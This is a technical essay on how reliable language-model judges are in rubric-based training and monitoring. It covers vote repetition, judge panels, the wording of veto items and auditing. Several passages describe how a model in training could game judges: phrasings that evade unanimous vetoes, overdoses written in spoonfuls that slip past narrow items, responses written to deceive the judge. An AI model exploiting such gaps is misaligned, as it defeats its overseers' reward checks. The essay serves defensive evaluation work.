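How much a judge's verdicts vary between calls depends partly on its temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output. At temperature zero, the model nearly always picks its most probable next word, so a repeated call mostly reproduces the first verdict. The judges in *V-Rubrics* run at temperature zero, so repeating the same call would add little information.

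At normal temperature, a judge's votes vary much more on some questions than on others. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose between two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6 percent of the choices differed from the judge's majority choice. But about three in ten questions got the same verdict all 50 times, while on more than a quarter, over 20 percent of the verdicts went against the majority. It took 11 votes on average to reproduce the 50-vote majority with 95 percent probability.

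Choosing between two similar answers is probably harder than checking whether an answer recommends aspirin, so a veto item may need fewer votes. More importantly, 11 votes show only what the judge usually concludes, which can still be wrong. In a smaller test with ten of the questions, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25 percent of cases. Repeated calls with one prompt can't reveal an error caused by that prompt.

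### Where voting stops helping

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this limit on mathematical proofs in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They wanted to discard invalid proofs automatically while losing few valid ones, much as a veto should cancel responses with violations but spare good ones. They had GPT-OSS-120B judge each proof up to 64 times, then chose the threshold of "reject" votes that caught the most invalid proofs while rejecting at most 5 percent of the valid ones.

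On problems from the Putnam competition for university students, the judge caught 41.4 percent of invalid proofs with 16 votes and 39.7 percent with 64. On research-level problems, it caught 35.6 percent with either number of votes. More votes give a more precise estimate of how often the judge would reject a given proof, but they don't change that rate. If the judge rejects some valid proofs as often as invalid ones, no threshold can separate them.

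In one test, the researchers chose the threshold using 100 official solutions to other Putnam problems, again aiming to reject at most 5 percent of valid proofs, with a statistical safety margin. The judge rejected at least two of these correct solutions in all 16 votes. Even rejecting a proof only when the votes were unanimous therefore could not meet the target with that margin, so the procedure accepted every proof, including invalid ones.

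Requiring all 16 votes also missed many invalid proofs. On the Putnam problems, it caught only 19.7 percent, about half of the 38.4 percent that the best threshold caught.

Nie and colleagues got better results by changing the question in the follow-up calls. One call searches the proof for possible errors and describes each one. Further calls check whether a particular error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. With the same model and the same 5 percent limit, the share of invalid proofs caught rose from 38.4 to 70.4 percent on the Putnam problems and from 35.9 to 58.0 percent on the research problems. The method also searches parts of the proof separately, so not all of the gain comes from the more specific question.

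A veto check could use the same idea. The first call would have to point to the sentence that recommends aspirin, and the second would check whether that sentence recommends giving it to the child. If the first call pointed to "Do not give aspirin to a child", the second would have a good chance of catching the mistake. The gain may be smaller than for proofs, because a veto item already specifies one fault, while an error in a proof can be anywhere.

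### Panels of different judges

A panel of different models may catch errors that repeated calls to one model would miss, because one judge may correctly read a sentence that another always misreads. This advantage shrinks when the models make the same mistakes, which happens much more often than one might expect.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine leading models from seven model families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which resembles deciding whether a response amounts to a recommendation. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. By the formula used earlier for groups of answers, nine judges then provide about as much independent information as two:

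9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

As the panel grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, so no panel of similar judges, however large, would match three independent ones. Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96 independent ones. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99 percent for independent judges. If vetoes behaved like these verdicts, about one in 11 unanimous vetoes would be false.

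The panel was also barely more accurate than its best judge on the main dataset (72.0 percent versus 71.8 percent), and on two other datasets the best judge beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or using a standard statistical method for combining votes, recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The majority vote of 100 people determined the correct answer for each item, and some items are ambiguous, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings.

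Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and together they provided as much information as 1.41 independent judges. The errors of a leading model and a small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07.

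However, the weaker models make more mistakes, so adding them can make a panel's verdicts less accurate even when it adds independent information. A panel of 11 leading and open-weight judges provided as much information as 3.83 independent votes, but its majority was right on 91.5 percent of pairs, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone.

A rough calculation shows the same trade-off for vetoes. Suppose the first judge has a false-veto rate of 3 percent and a recall of 90 percent, and the veto holds only if a second judge agrees. In the first two rows, the second judge has the same rates. In the third, it is weaker, with a false-veto rate of 10 percent and a recall of 70 percent. Hossain and colleagues measured the correlations used in the last two rows.

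| Second judge | Correlation of errors | Both wrongly report a violation | Both catch a real violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent | 0 | 0.09% | 81% |
| Leading model from another company | 0.56 | 1.7% | 86% |
| Weaker open-weight model | 0.07 | 0.7% | 64% |

The second leading model prevents less than half of the false vetoes. The weaker one prevents more than three quarters, but the pair that includes it misses over a third of real violations. The correlations come from a different task, so a developer would have to measure them on their own veto items.

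Judges share errors on rubric criteria too. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the verdicts of three language models on 84 cases where a decision model, a cheaper alternative to a language-model judge, was confidently wrong. Of these 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, compared with about 121 expected. The text of the criterion may clearly support the judges' answer, while the human label departs from the text. In that case the remedy is to rewrite the criterion, and a larger panel would only repeat the verdict.

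### A panel used in training

Gupta and Joshi, whose survey cites the finding about nine judges and two effective votes, note that the methods they reviewed for combining correlated judges have not been tested in reinforcement learning. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) did test simpler ways of combining two judges, by training Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and scientific rubrics. Each judge gave each response one overall score, so the experiment had no veto items, but it shows what can happen when judges disagree about a reward.

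| Judges used in medical training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| Average of these two | 0.307 |
| Average of these two, without responses they disagreed on | 0.347 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same, without responses they disagreed on | 0.364 |

Averaging two judges' scores was worse than using the better judge alone. The gain came from ignoring responses on which the judges strongly disagreed, about 5 percent of responses for the first pair. The training program replaces the reward of each such response with the average reward of the others in its group, which gives it an advantage of zero.

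This suggests a third option for a disputed veto besides applying or dropping it, which is to ignore the response. In the earlier example of eight responses, a false veto on the best response gave it an advantage of −2.43. If a second judge disagrees and the program ignores the response, its advantage is 0. The two responses worth 0.8 then get +1.33 and the worst gets −1.78. The model learns nothing from the best response, but the other seven keep their correct order and it still learns from the differences among them.

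The method has two weaknesses. First, its results depended heavily on the threshold for disagreement. On a subset of the medical test, the first pair scored 0.330 when training ignored 5 percent of responses, but only 0.251 when it ignored 14 percent, below the untrained model's 0.266. Second, on a science benchmark, the best combination did not score significantly higher than the best single judge (0.412 compared with 0.406, over five training runs).

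Liu and colleagues also warn that the filter could discard cases in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the other misses. This is a serious drawback for a veto against dangerous advice, because the dangerous answer would no longer earn a high reward, but training would not discourage it either.

### The MagicSchool evaluators

The most detailed account of repeated votes in practice comes from monitoring. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, reduced false alarms in its quality checks. The company's language-model judges, which it calls evaluators, check the tools' responses for particular faults, such as false claims, excessive praise or mishandling of a student in crisis. When an evaluator reports a fault, an analyst may review the case and decide whether the product needs a change.

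Over six months, the evaluators made 2.5 million checks and reported about 140,000 faults. A second model failed to confirm 94 percent of these faults, so most of the reports were wrong or at least not reproducible. In one incident, an update to a judge model lowered the share of responses that passed the factual accuracy check from 97 to 11 percent in a single day, although the responses had not become worse.

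The team then revised 21 evaluators. Each now runs the same judge with the same instructions up to five times and reports a fault only if every run finds it. The check stops at the first run that finds no fault. Split votes go into a separate record that analysts can consult, not the main queue. Seven evaluators use five runs, two use four, seven use three, and five still use a single run.

To compare the old and new versions, the team used 2,482 artificial requests designed to provoke faults, with responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

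| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reported faults | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct reports | 24 | 43 |
| False reports | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

False reports fell by 99 percent, and the number of correct reports rose. The new evaluators also caught every case in a separate set of severe failures. The team checked the 88 later reports by hand but checked the earlier 4,002 with both fixed rules and human review, so the two precision figures aren't exactly comparable. They also chose the final settings using the same 2,482 cases, which probably makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be on new cases.

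Repeated votes account for only part of the improvement, because the team changed the judge models and the wording of the instructions at the same time. In an early trial, the team kept the wording fixed and ran three evaluators three times each instead of once. Reports fell by about 40 percent on average. If the errors had been independent, with a false-report rate of a few percent, nearly all false reports would have disappeared. Almost all of the original reports across the suite were false, so most of the errors were probably systematic.

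Other results support this. Two of the three evaluators in that trial ended up with a single run. The evaluator for reading level also uses one run, and its share of reported faults still fell from 11.28 percent to zero, so its whole improvement came from the judge and the wording. The team's records suggest that the wording changes were the main cause of the overall gain, although no experiment separated the effects of the judge, the wording and the number of runs.

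Stopping at the first pass kept the average on this test close to one call per case. The team considered panels of different models but found them too complicated to maintain for 21 evaluators. Repeated runs were also easier to transfer when a new model came out.

These results concern monitoring, where an analyst can overrule a false report and a missed fault stays out of the queue. The team says the unanimous rule would not suit a system that blocks harmful content in real time. In training, nobody reviews individual vetoes, so at a precision of 48.9 percent, about half of them would still penalize responses with no violation.

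A model in training can also adapt to the voting rule. Suppose it finds a way of phrasing a violation that the judge catches in 80 percent of calls. A single vote would veto the response 80 percent of the time, but a rule requiring five unanimous votes would veto it only 33 percent of the time. The response would then keep its credit in about two cases out of three, and GRPO may reinforce that phrasing. MagicSchool's evaluators checked a fixed set of responses, so no model was adapting to their votes.

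### When a judge call fails

Each extra vote is another call that can fail. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian and colleagues veto a response only for a confirmed violation, but a single readable verdict that the response committed the violation counts as confirmation, without repeated votes. If the check of a pitfall item fails, the system retries the call up to three times, pausing longer before each attempt. If the retries also fail, the item does not trigger the veto.

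The system treats other failed calls differently. If it can't determine whether the final answer is correct, the response gets no credit for it. If the call that checks a positive criterion fails, the response also earns zero for that criterion in the version that combines everything into one reward. The version that calculates a separate advantage for each criterion instead leaves the response out of the comparison on that criterion. These defaults limit what a model could gain by writing text that breaks the judge. Such text might help a response escape the veto, but in the single-reward version the response would also lose credit for every other check that failed.

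With several votes, a missing vote should never count towards a veto. The safest rule requires a fixed number of votes that report a violation, such as three. Requiring only that the votes received agree is weaker, because if two of three calls fail, a single vote decides. This rule can even veto a response when every call fails, because many programming languages evaluate "all votes report a violation" as true for an empty list.

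Requiring a fixed number of votes lowers recall somewhat when calls fail. If 2 percent of calls still fail after all retries, the recall of three unanimous votes falls from 72.9 to 68.6 percent. A developer should also count failed calls separately from passes, because otherwise a faulty connection to the judge looks the same as a model that has stopped committing the violation.

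## Wording veto items so that they fire less often by mistake

Repeated votes do not correct a misreading caused by the item's wording. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) compared its judge, Sauron, with human labels on 2,586 criteria for personal-assistant agents. Sauron and the human labelers disagreed on 65 criteria. In 62 of those cases, they agreed about what the agent had done but read the criterion differently.

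In fourteen of the 65, Sauron reported a violation of a prohibition where the annotators saw none, which is the kind of error that causes false vetoes. One item prohibited changes to subscriptions and added, in brackets, "any modification other than the requested MEMORY.md update". The agent had written to a different memory file, which Sauron counted as a violation but the annotators considered outside the item's scope.

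The wording of a prohibition determines which responses trigger the penalty. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) includes a "strengthen" operation in its instructions for rewriting penalties. When a penalty no longer separates responses, this operation widens it to cover weaker, implicit or partial forms of the fault so that it separates them again. Widening a veto this way is risky because the added responses are the debatable ones. Most of the edits below make the set of responses that trigger the veto smaller or its boundary clearer.

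### Three edits

Rohlfs and colleagues cut false alarms at MagicSchool by combining rewording, repeated runs and new judge models. For the rewording, they used three standard edits to the evaluators' instructions.

The first edit makes the item require an unambiguous violation, so debatable cases pass. A judge that is asked only whether an answer is "biased" has to draw a line somewhere, and it will veto some harmless answers.

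The second requires the fault to appear throughout the response, so an essay with a single stiff sentence no longer fails a check for artificial style.

The third replaces a list of separate triggers with one judgment of the whole response. Each trigger on a list, like each extra veto item in a rubric, is another chance for a false alarm.

The team applied the third edit to 11 of its 21 evaluators, the first to 10 and the second to six.

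### The Sycophancy evaluator

MagicSchool's Sycophancy evaluator checks for excessive, unearned praise of students. Its old instructions listed four triggers, any one of which was enough to fail an answer. One trigger was three or more praise phrases in a short span. The judge could fail an answer on that count alone, so it failed warm answers that also corrected the student, such as one that credits a paragraph with identifying both causes and then suggests how to sharpen the second.

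The old text already required the praise to be "unambiguously excessive". This did little good, presumably because counting phrases is easier than judging excess.

Under the new instructions, a response fails only if four conditions all hold:

1. The judge can quote the flattery.
2. The fault is clear on a careful first reading.
3. Flattery is the main substance of the response, with no real content around it.
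4. The flattery belongs to one of the four old categories.

The veto now also requires at least five phrases of praise, and the praise must visibly displace educational content. The judge may use the count only to support a conclusion it has already reached. If it has to search the answer sentence by sentence to find five phrases, it must pass the answer. The warm answer with a correction now passes because of the third condition.

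This example illustrates the mechanism better than the size of the gain, because the old evaluator flagged only about eight of the 2,482 benchmark cases (0.32 percent) and the new one flagged none. Both caught every severe case in a separate test set.

Joining conditions with "and" also makes a veto item miss more real violations. If a judge correctly recognizes each of four conditions in 95 percent of real violations, independently, it recognizes all four in only 81 percent. The third condition seems especially likely to let through violations in one of the old categories, in which the tutor reverses an opinion under pressure. A tutor that gives in to a student's wrong claim in one sentence and then writes three useful paragraphs would probably pass.

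### The Shallow evaluator

The largest change came in the Shallow evaluator, which checks for answers that lack depth or reasoning. After all three edits, the share of benchmark cases it flagged fell from 54.71 to 0.12 percent, or from about 1,358 cases to three. It still caught all 29 severe test cases, including an answer that explained why mitochondria are the "powerhouse of the cell" by saying that they make energy and that this is important.

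Nobody labelled the benchmark case by case, so these percentages are not false-alarm rates. The team also replaced the single run with five runs that must all find the fault, but kept the same judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The extra runs cannot explain the whole fall. If the five verdicts were independent and every case were equally likely to be flagged, five runs with the old wording would still have flagged 0.5471⁵ of the cases, or 4.9 percent. Any tendency to flag the same cases again would raise that share. The drop from at least 4.9 percent to 0.12 percent must therefore come from the new text.

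The same reasoning applies to the Writing artifact evaluator, which checks for marks of AI-style prose. It received only one of the three edits, the pervasiveness requirement, and went from one run to four with the same judge model. Its share of flagged cases fell from 43.71 to 0.04 percent, whereas four runs of the old version would still have flagged at least 3.7 percent. For evaluators that flagged few cases to begin with, the figures cannot separate the effect of the new wording from that of the extra runs.

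### Which edits suit a veto

Requiring an unambiguous violation suits most vetoes, since a fault that reasonable people dispute is a poor reason to cancel a whole reward.

Requiring a fault to be pervasive suits only faults of degree, such as padding, repetition or flattery, and not faults that can do harm in one sentence. If an answer about the feverish child contains 20 correct sentences and one that recommends ten times the right dose of paracetamol, a judge following this edit would pass it because the error isn't pervasive, and the child could die. MagicSchool used the edit only for evaluators of tone, teaching and writing style, and for none of the four evaluators in its critical category. Its student safety evaluator received only one of the three edits, the requirement that a violation be unambiguous.

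Merging a list of triggers into one overall judgment makes sense when they are all symptoms of one fault, as they were in the Sycophancy evaluator. But an item that lists aspirin, overdoses and delayed emergency care covers three separate dangers, and a judge weighing the whole response might excuse one of them because the answer avoids the other two. Separate items are safer in this case, even though each adds its own false vetoes.

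Some items are too broad for these edits to fix. MagicSchool also had five evaluators that checked whether a response followed its instructions, which could be long and varied between conversations. Even the best versions flagged between 2.23 and 20.72 percent of the benchmark. The team decided it would be more productive to choose the most important instructions and write a specific evaluator for each. "The response follows all instructions" is therefore a poor veto item.

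### Default to pass and quoted evidence

MagicSchool's standard practice also requires the judge to pass the response when in doubt and to quote the text that shows the fault.

The effect of a default verdict depends on how the item is worded. Sauron marks a criterion as met only if verified evidence supports it, and as unmet otherwise. This rule protects good responses when the veto item is "The response recommends aspirin", since an unsettled question counts as no violation, but it triggers a veto whenever the judge cannot settle the question if the item is "The response does not recommend aspirin". Two of Sauron's 65 disagreements arose when it ran out of search budget and marked as unmet a criterion that people considered met. An instruction such as "If unsure, report no violation" avoids the problem because it specifies the outcome directly, rather than whether to mark the criterion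 as met or unmet.

Requiring the judge to quote the response stops vetoes that have no basis in the text. If answer C never mentions aspirin, the judge has nothing to quote, and a simple program can check that a quoted sentence occurs in the response. The system also has to check that the quote supports the veto, because a judge could quote "Do not give aspirin to a child" accurately and still be wrong to veto the answer.

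Sanayei and colleagues added such a check to Sauron. A separate model call is given only the claim and its cited passage, and judges whether the passage supports the claim. Removing this step lowered Sauron's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 0.03 from 0.96. Removing all claim checking lowered it by the same amount, so the gain came from testing what the passages mean. Sauron cost 40 percent less without any claim checking.

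In another test, the researchers planted faults in agents' transcripts. Sauron detected 97 percent of the faults and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the matching clean transcripts. Two other judges that also received the full transcripts wrongly flagged 7 and 13 percent. The judges differ in several ways, so evidence checking may explain only part of the gap.

Quotes work less well for omissions. If the item forbids leaving out the warning signs that call for a doctor, no quote from the response can prove the violation. The judge could instead list the passages that come closest and explain why each falls short, which at least makes it look for the content before reporting it missing.

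### Conditions to satisfy

Tian and colleagues word the pitfall items in V-Rubrics as conditions to satisfy. A score of 1 means the response avoided the fault, just as 1 means success on every other criterion. This removes one source of confusion, because the judge never has to mark a fault as "met".

Mixing the two forms can trigger a false veto even when the judge reads the response correctly. In three of Sauron's 65 disagreements, the judge and the annotators agreed that no violation had occurred but gave opposite verdicts. Sauron answered "unmet" because the bad behaviour was absent, while the annotators' label was "met". A formula that followed the annotators' convention, in which "unmet" means a violation, would have cancelled the reward.

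However, a judge can more easily read extra requirements into the positive form, for example by failing an answer that never warns against aspirin. No one appears to have compared the two forms on the same prohibitions, so a developer should try both on real responses.

In either form, the item should contain the facts the judge needs. V-Rubrics' judge is not given the image, so its rubric writer has to replace "clearly states what the chart shows" with the finding itself, such as an 80 percent rise in revenue in February. *RubricArmor* (2026), a method for generating rubrics, also calls for a clear pass boundary and forbids obligations that the task does not support.

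If an item applies only in some situations, its text should also cover the case where it does not apply. One of Sauron's criteria required an agent to recheck its data after the user asked whether a total was complete. The user never asked, and Sauron failed the agent for not rechecking. *PReMISE* (2026) repairs rubrics by editing their text, and its standard edits include adding applicability conditions and replacing abstract terms with observable ones. It allows only one applicability condition per criterion and 150 words in total. Its edits mainly target undeserved credit, but a length limit seems wise for vetoes too, since the judge could misread any added clause.

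### Narrow prohibitions

CARE's veto items are narrow because each one targets a trick the model has just used. In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only "a script", and the model returned Python code. A judge compared this with a reference answer, noticed that the model had used the wrong sense of "script", and added a veto item that requires a sports broadcast or announcement script, not a programming script. This item is very unlikely to veto a good answer by mistake.

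Li and colleagues instruct the judge to write veto items without vague words like "appropriate" or "unnecessary", and to name the unwanted pattern and give an example. Instead of "unnecessary disclaimers", an item should name moral disclaimers, such as human rights warnings, that the user didn't ask for and that are unrelated to the task.

The judge does not always manage this. After a model mixed Chinese characters into an Arabic answer, the judge wrote an item that allows only Arabic and bans "any unauthorized code-switching". "Unauthorized" is as vague as the words on the forbidden list, and a judge applying the item strictly would veto an Arabic answer that gives a company's name in Latin letters. Banning whole sentences or phrases in another language, with an exception for names and technical terms, would stop the same kind of language mixing.

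### Leaving the decision to code

For items that depend on a specific value, such as a time or a number, Yu and colleagues have a language model extract the value from the response and then use code to compare it with the target. The model isn't given the target, so it can't copy it. The code can treat 2/3 and 4/6 as equal.

They forbid rubric writers from presenting a judgment as a value. For example, a writer could ask the model to return "true" if a man is wearing a red hat and standing to the left of a bicycle, and have the code check for "true". The code would then add nothing, because the model would still make the decision.

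The evidence that this division of labour prevents wrong rejections is weak. On ordinary responses, the system judged 95.0 percent of criteria correctly with the code and 95.3 percent without it. The measured benefit was on responses written to trick the judge, where the code reduced the rate of undeserved credit from 21.2 percent to 18.0 percent. For a veto, code always applies the same limit and makes no arithmetic mistakes, but the model can still extract the wrong number.

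In this design, a response that does not state the required value fails the check. That is right for required content, but for a prohibition the code must treat a missing value as no violation, or it will veto every answer that does not mention a dose.

### Rewriting "gives unsafe advice"

Suppose the fever rubric contains the veto item "The response gives unsafe advice". A good way to test it is with a harmless answer that a careless judge could mistake for a dangerous one:

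"For a child of 14 kg, give 210 mg of paracetamol every six hours, up to 840 mg in 24 hours. Do not give aspirin. If she is drinking well, you can look after her at home tonight."

In this example, a doctor has set the rubric's limits at 15 mg per kilogram for one dose and 60 mg per kilogram for 24 hours, and the answer recommends exactly the maximum. The table shows six successive versions of the item and the verdicts that each wording allows. These verdicts are not results from a real judge.

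| Version of the item | Borderline answer |
|---|---|
| 1. "The response gives unsafe advice." | The judge could veto it for mentioning aspirin, for the 840 mg or for advising care at home. |
| 2. "The response recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol." | Aspirin and home care no longer matter, but the judge may consider the maximum dose dangerous. |
| 3. "The response tells the parent to give more than 30 mg of paracetamol per kilogram at one time." | 210 mg is 15 mg per kilogram, so it passes. A judge that takes 840 mg for a single dose gets 60 and vetoes it. |
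| 4. Version 3, plus "A 24-hour total is not a single dose, and a warning is not an instruction." | The text now rules out that mistake, though a careless judge may still make it. |
| 5. Version 4, plus "Quote the instruction. If no sentence clearly gives one, report no violation." | To object to the 840 mg, the judge must quote "up to 840 mg in 24 hours", which exposes the error to a second check. |
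| 6. A model extracts the single dose and the weight, and code compares the result with 30. | 210 / 14 = 15, so it passes unless the model extracts the wrong number. |

The third version deliberately sets the limit at twice the permitted dose. An answer that rounds 210 mg up to 220 mg slightly exceeds the doctor's limit, but it should not lose its whole reward for that. An ordinary criterion can deduct points for doses between 15 and 30 mg per kilogram, so that the veto applies only to clear overdoses.

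Each version also has to fire on a real violation. An answer that recommends 2,100 mg instead of 210 mg gives a dose of 150 mg per kilogram, which all six versions cover. Aspirin keeps its own veto item, and a third item could cover failure to send a child with emergency symptoms to a doctor.

### What narrow wording misses

The final version has gaps that the vague one did not. It lets through an overdose of ibuprofen. It also lets through any dose given in spoonfuls of syrup, because the answer contains no number of milligrams to extract. An answer that recommends 210 mg every two hours passes as well, since each dose is within the single-dose limit, but the total over 24 hours is 2,520 mg, three times the daily maximum.

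Answers that give an overdose in spoonfuls may be rare before training. But if the veto fires on overdoses in milligrams but not on those in spoonfuls, GRPO favours the spoonful answers whenever the model happens to write them. The veto would then fire less and less often, just as it would if the model had learned to give safe doses.

Training runs by Li and colleagues suggest that a model eventually learns to exploit gaps in any fixed rubric. When the rubric stayed the same, their model's win rate against reference answers from GPT-4.1 peaked around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general criteria against tricks only delayed the decline until about step 220, so broad wording is not a reliable safeguard. With CARE, which kept revising the rubric, the win rate rose over all 300 steps. These runs differ in more than the wording of vetoes, but they support revising items during training.

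Adding a new item for every gap brings back the false vetoes that narrow wording was supposed to remove, because the overall false-veto rate is close to the sum of the items' rates. Extending an existing item is better where possible, for instance by having the code also check the total dose over 24 hours.

Softer wording can also let through the cases that matter most. One candidate revision of MagicSchool's student safety evaluator was tested on a student who had written "I can't take this anymore, everything is falling apart" alongside a question about schoolwork. The revision passed an answer that dealt with the schoolwork and ignored the distress. The team rejected it for this reason, even though the aim was to reduce false alarms.

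A developer can cover some of the gaps left by a narrow veto by keeping the broad item as an ordinary criterion. "The response gives unsafe advice" then still lowers the reward for the answer with the spoonful overdose. If the judge wrongly applies this criterion to a good answer, that answer loses a tenth of the available reward instead of all of it.

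## Auditing items and deciding which ones may veto

Better wording and repeated votes reduce an item's errors but don't show how many remain. To measure the remaining errors, the developer audits each candidate item on responses that people have already checked, then gives a veto only to items that pass.

Even the most important criteria need auditing before they get a veto, because judges are not clearly more reliable on them. *Autorubric* compares the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 criteria for three research systems. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judges' agreement was 0.48 on the least important criteria, 0.57 on the middle group and 0.53 on the most important. For the best of the three systems, agreement on the most important criteria was only 0.31. A model that improves in training may therefore become harder to judge on the items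 that would carry a veto.

The kind of criterion is a better guide. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a human check of 600 GPT-4o verdicts, in which most disagreements concerned soft qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity rather than hard facts or explicit constraints. So "The response recommends aspirin" is a more promising veto item than "The response is unclear about when to see a doctor".

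### Testing an item on clean responses and violations

An audit needs clean responses, which show the false-veto rate, and known violations, which show the recall. The developer should use the same judge, prompt and voting rule as in training, since a change in any of them can change both rates. The results lead to one of four decisions:

- Grant the veto if the item rarely fires on clean responses and catches enough of the violations.
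- Reword the item and test it again if its false vetoes have a common cause.
- Demote it to an ordinary weighted criterion if it detects a real fault but makes too many mistakes.
- Drop it if it forbids something harmless or its verdicts carry no information.

Testing only on clean responses would favour items that never fire, because their false-veto rate is zero. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) uses production records to identify checks that never fire or fire constantly. A developer preparing a training run can also plant violations in responses and check whether the item fires, much as software engineers insert faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them.

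An audit can find some bad items before anyone labels a response. The audit protocol in *SERPO* (2026), a method that revises rubrics during training, checks for criteria that trigger at a nearly constant rate, score bad responses above good ones, or track response length. For medical prompts, it also checks for negative criteria that merely restate missing content. If the fever rubric already gives credit for advising fluids, a veto item against "failing to advise fluids" would make a response lose all its credit over one ordinary omission.

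An item can be wrong even if the judge applies it perfectly. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tests for this by editing responses. In one example, the prompt asks which of four numbers is prime, and a candidate criterion requires two separate reasoning steps. The system rejected the criterion because one answer already justified its choice in a single step, and splitting that step in two did not improve the answer. A judge did prefer another good answer to a version edited to violate the criterion, but that edit had removed the whole justification. A developer can test a veto item the same way, by taking a good answer that violates it and making the smallest edit that complies. If the edit does not improve the answer, the item should not be allowed to veto.

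For each criterion worth saving, *PReMISE* collects wrong acceptances, wrong rejections, borderline cases and unstable verdicts, along with examples of correct ones. A language model proposes new wording from these cases, and the method accepts a revision only if the criterion's reliability stays above a set minimum.

### MagicSchool's two test sets

MagicSchool's team tested its evaluators on two sets of artificial cases. The first is the 2,482-case benchmark used in the earlier comparison of old and new evaluators. It covers 12 products and a range of school levels, subjects and tasks, and the team designed most cases to be difficult to judge but acceptable. The second set contains 570 severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each evaluator. The team generated most of these with language models, but wrote the safety-critical ones largely by hand because commercial models refused to produce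 them. People reviewed every failure and discarded borderline cases.

Rohlfs and colleagues earlier included random samples of real conversations in their benchmark, but real failures were so rare that they used most of their judge calls on responses that passed or raised false alarms. A training team will have the same problem with a rare violation and will usually have to write examples of it on purpose.

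Using both sets kept the team from reducing one kind of error by increasing the other. An evaluator in the critical category had to catch all its severe failures before the team considered how rarely it fired on the benchmark. For example, the old mathematics evaluator fired on only 0.32 percent of the benchmark but missed more than a quarter of the severe failures. The new version caught them all and fired on 0.40 percent of the benchmark.

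How often an item fires is a poor guide to whether it should have a veto. After the revision, the evaluators that flagged the most benchmark cases were Completeness (20), Well-formedness (16) and Truncation (14). The team read these cases and found that all 20 Completeness reports were false and all 30 of the others were correct. (A caption in the paper's appendix counts the Completeness reports as correct, but that would give these three evaluators 50 correct reports, more than the total of 43 for all evaluators.) As a veto item, Completeness would have cancelled 20 good responses and no bad ones.

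Nobody labelled all 2,482 cases in this example, because estimating a false-veto rate requires reading only the cases that an item flags. For Completeness, 20 false reports in 2,482 cases give a rate of about 0.8 percent, as long as nearly all the cases are clean. Labelling every case would take far longer. Peng and colleagues spent about 500 hours of skilled work on 2,458 verdicts on long reports and coding transcripts, or roughly 12 minutes per verdict. Their two independent sets of human labels agreed on only 90.4 percent of items before the team resolved the differences, so a second person should check each apparent false veto before it counts against the item.

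The clean set should contain near misses, such as fever answers that warn against aspirin or recommend the maximum safe dose, because a random sample might contain too few to expose a systematic error. Near misses should be counted separately, since a set consisting mostly of them would overstate the overall false-veto rate.

The violations used in an audit should also vary in how hard they are to detect. Yu and colleagues tested their judge on 1,000 deliberately bad responses, in four groups of 250. It gave undeserved credit on 1.5 percent of criteria for irrelevant responses, 5.6 percent for plausible wrong answers, 11.5 percent for responses without a final answer, and 18.0 percent for responses written to deceive it. Recall measured only on blatant violations, like MagicSchool's severe failures, therefore probably overstates how many violations the judge will catch from a model that learns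 to hide them.

### What a small sample proves

Some of MagicSchool's evaluators faced only 12 severe failures and caught all 12. That does not establish a recall of 100 percent. An evaluator with a true recall of 73.5 percent would still catch 12 out of 12 in 2.5 percent of such tests:

0.735¹² = 0.025

Rohlfs and colleagues give 73.5 percent as the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval. For the student safety evaluator, which caught 79 out of 79, the lower end is 95.4 percent.

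The same reasoning applies to false vetoes. If the true false-veto rate were 1 percent, the probability of seeing none in 300 clean responses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. A test with no false vetoes in 300 clean responses therefore gives an upper bound on the rate of about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. The two-sided interval used for the MagicSchool figures gives 1.2 percent. When there are no false vetoes, the one-sided bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean responses.

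| Clean responses, none vetoed | Upper bound on the false-veto rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A rubric with five veto items requires each item to wrongly veto no more than 1 percent of clean responses. Demonstrating that rate would take 300 clean responses per item with no wrong vetoes. If an item wrongly vetoes three of the 300, its estimated rate is 1 percent, but the upper bound is about 2.6 percent.

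These bounds assume that the responses are independent tests of the item, but eight responses to one prompt may all trigger the same misreading or all avoid it. With the correlation of 0.53 that Xin measured for a mathematics checker, 300 responses, eight per prompt, carry as much information as about 64 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 to 4.6 percent. For an item that applies to many prompts, a developer should test one response per prompt.

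### A break-even rule

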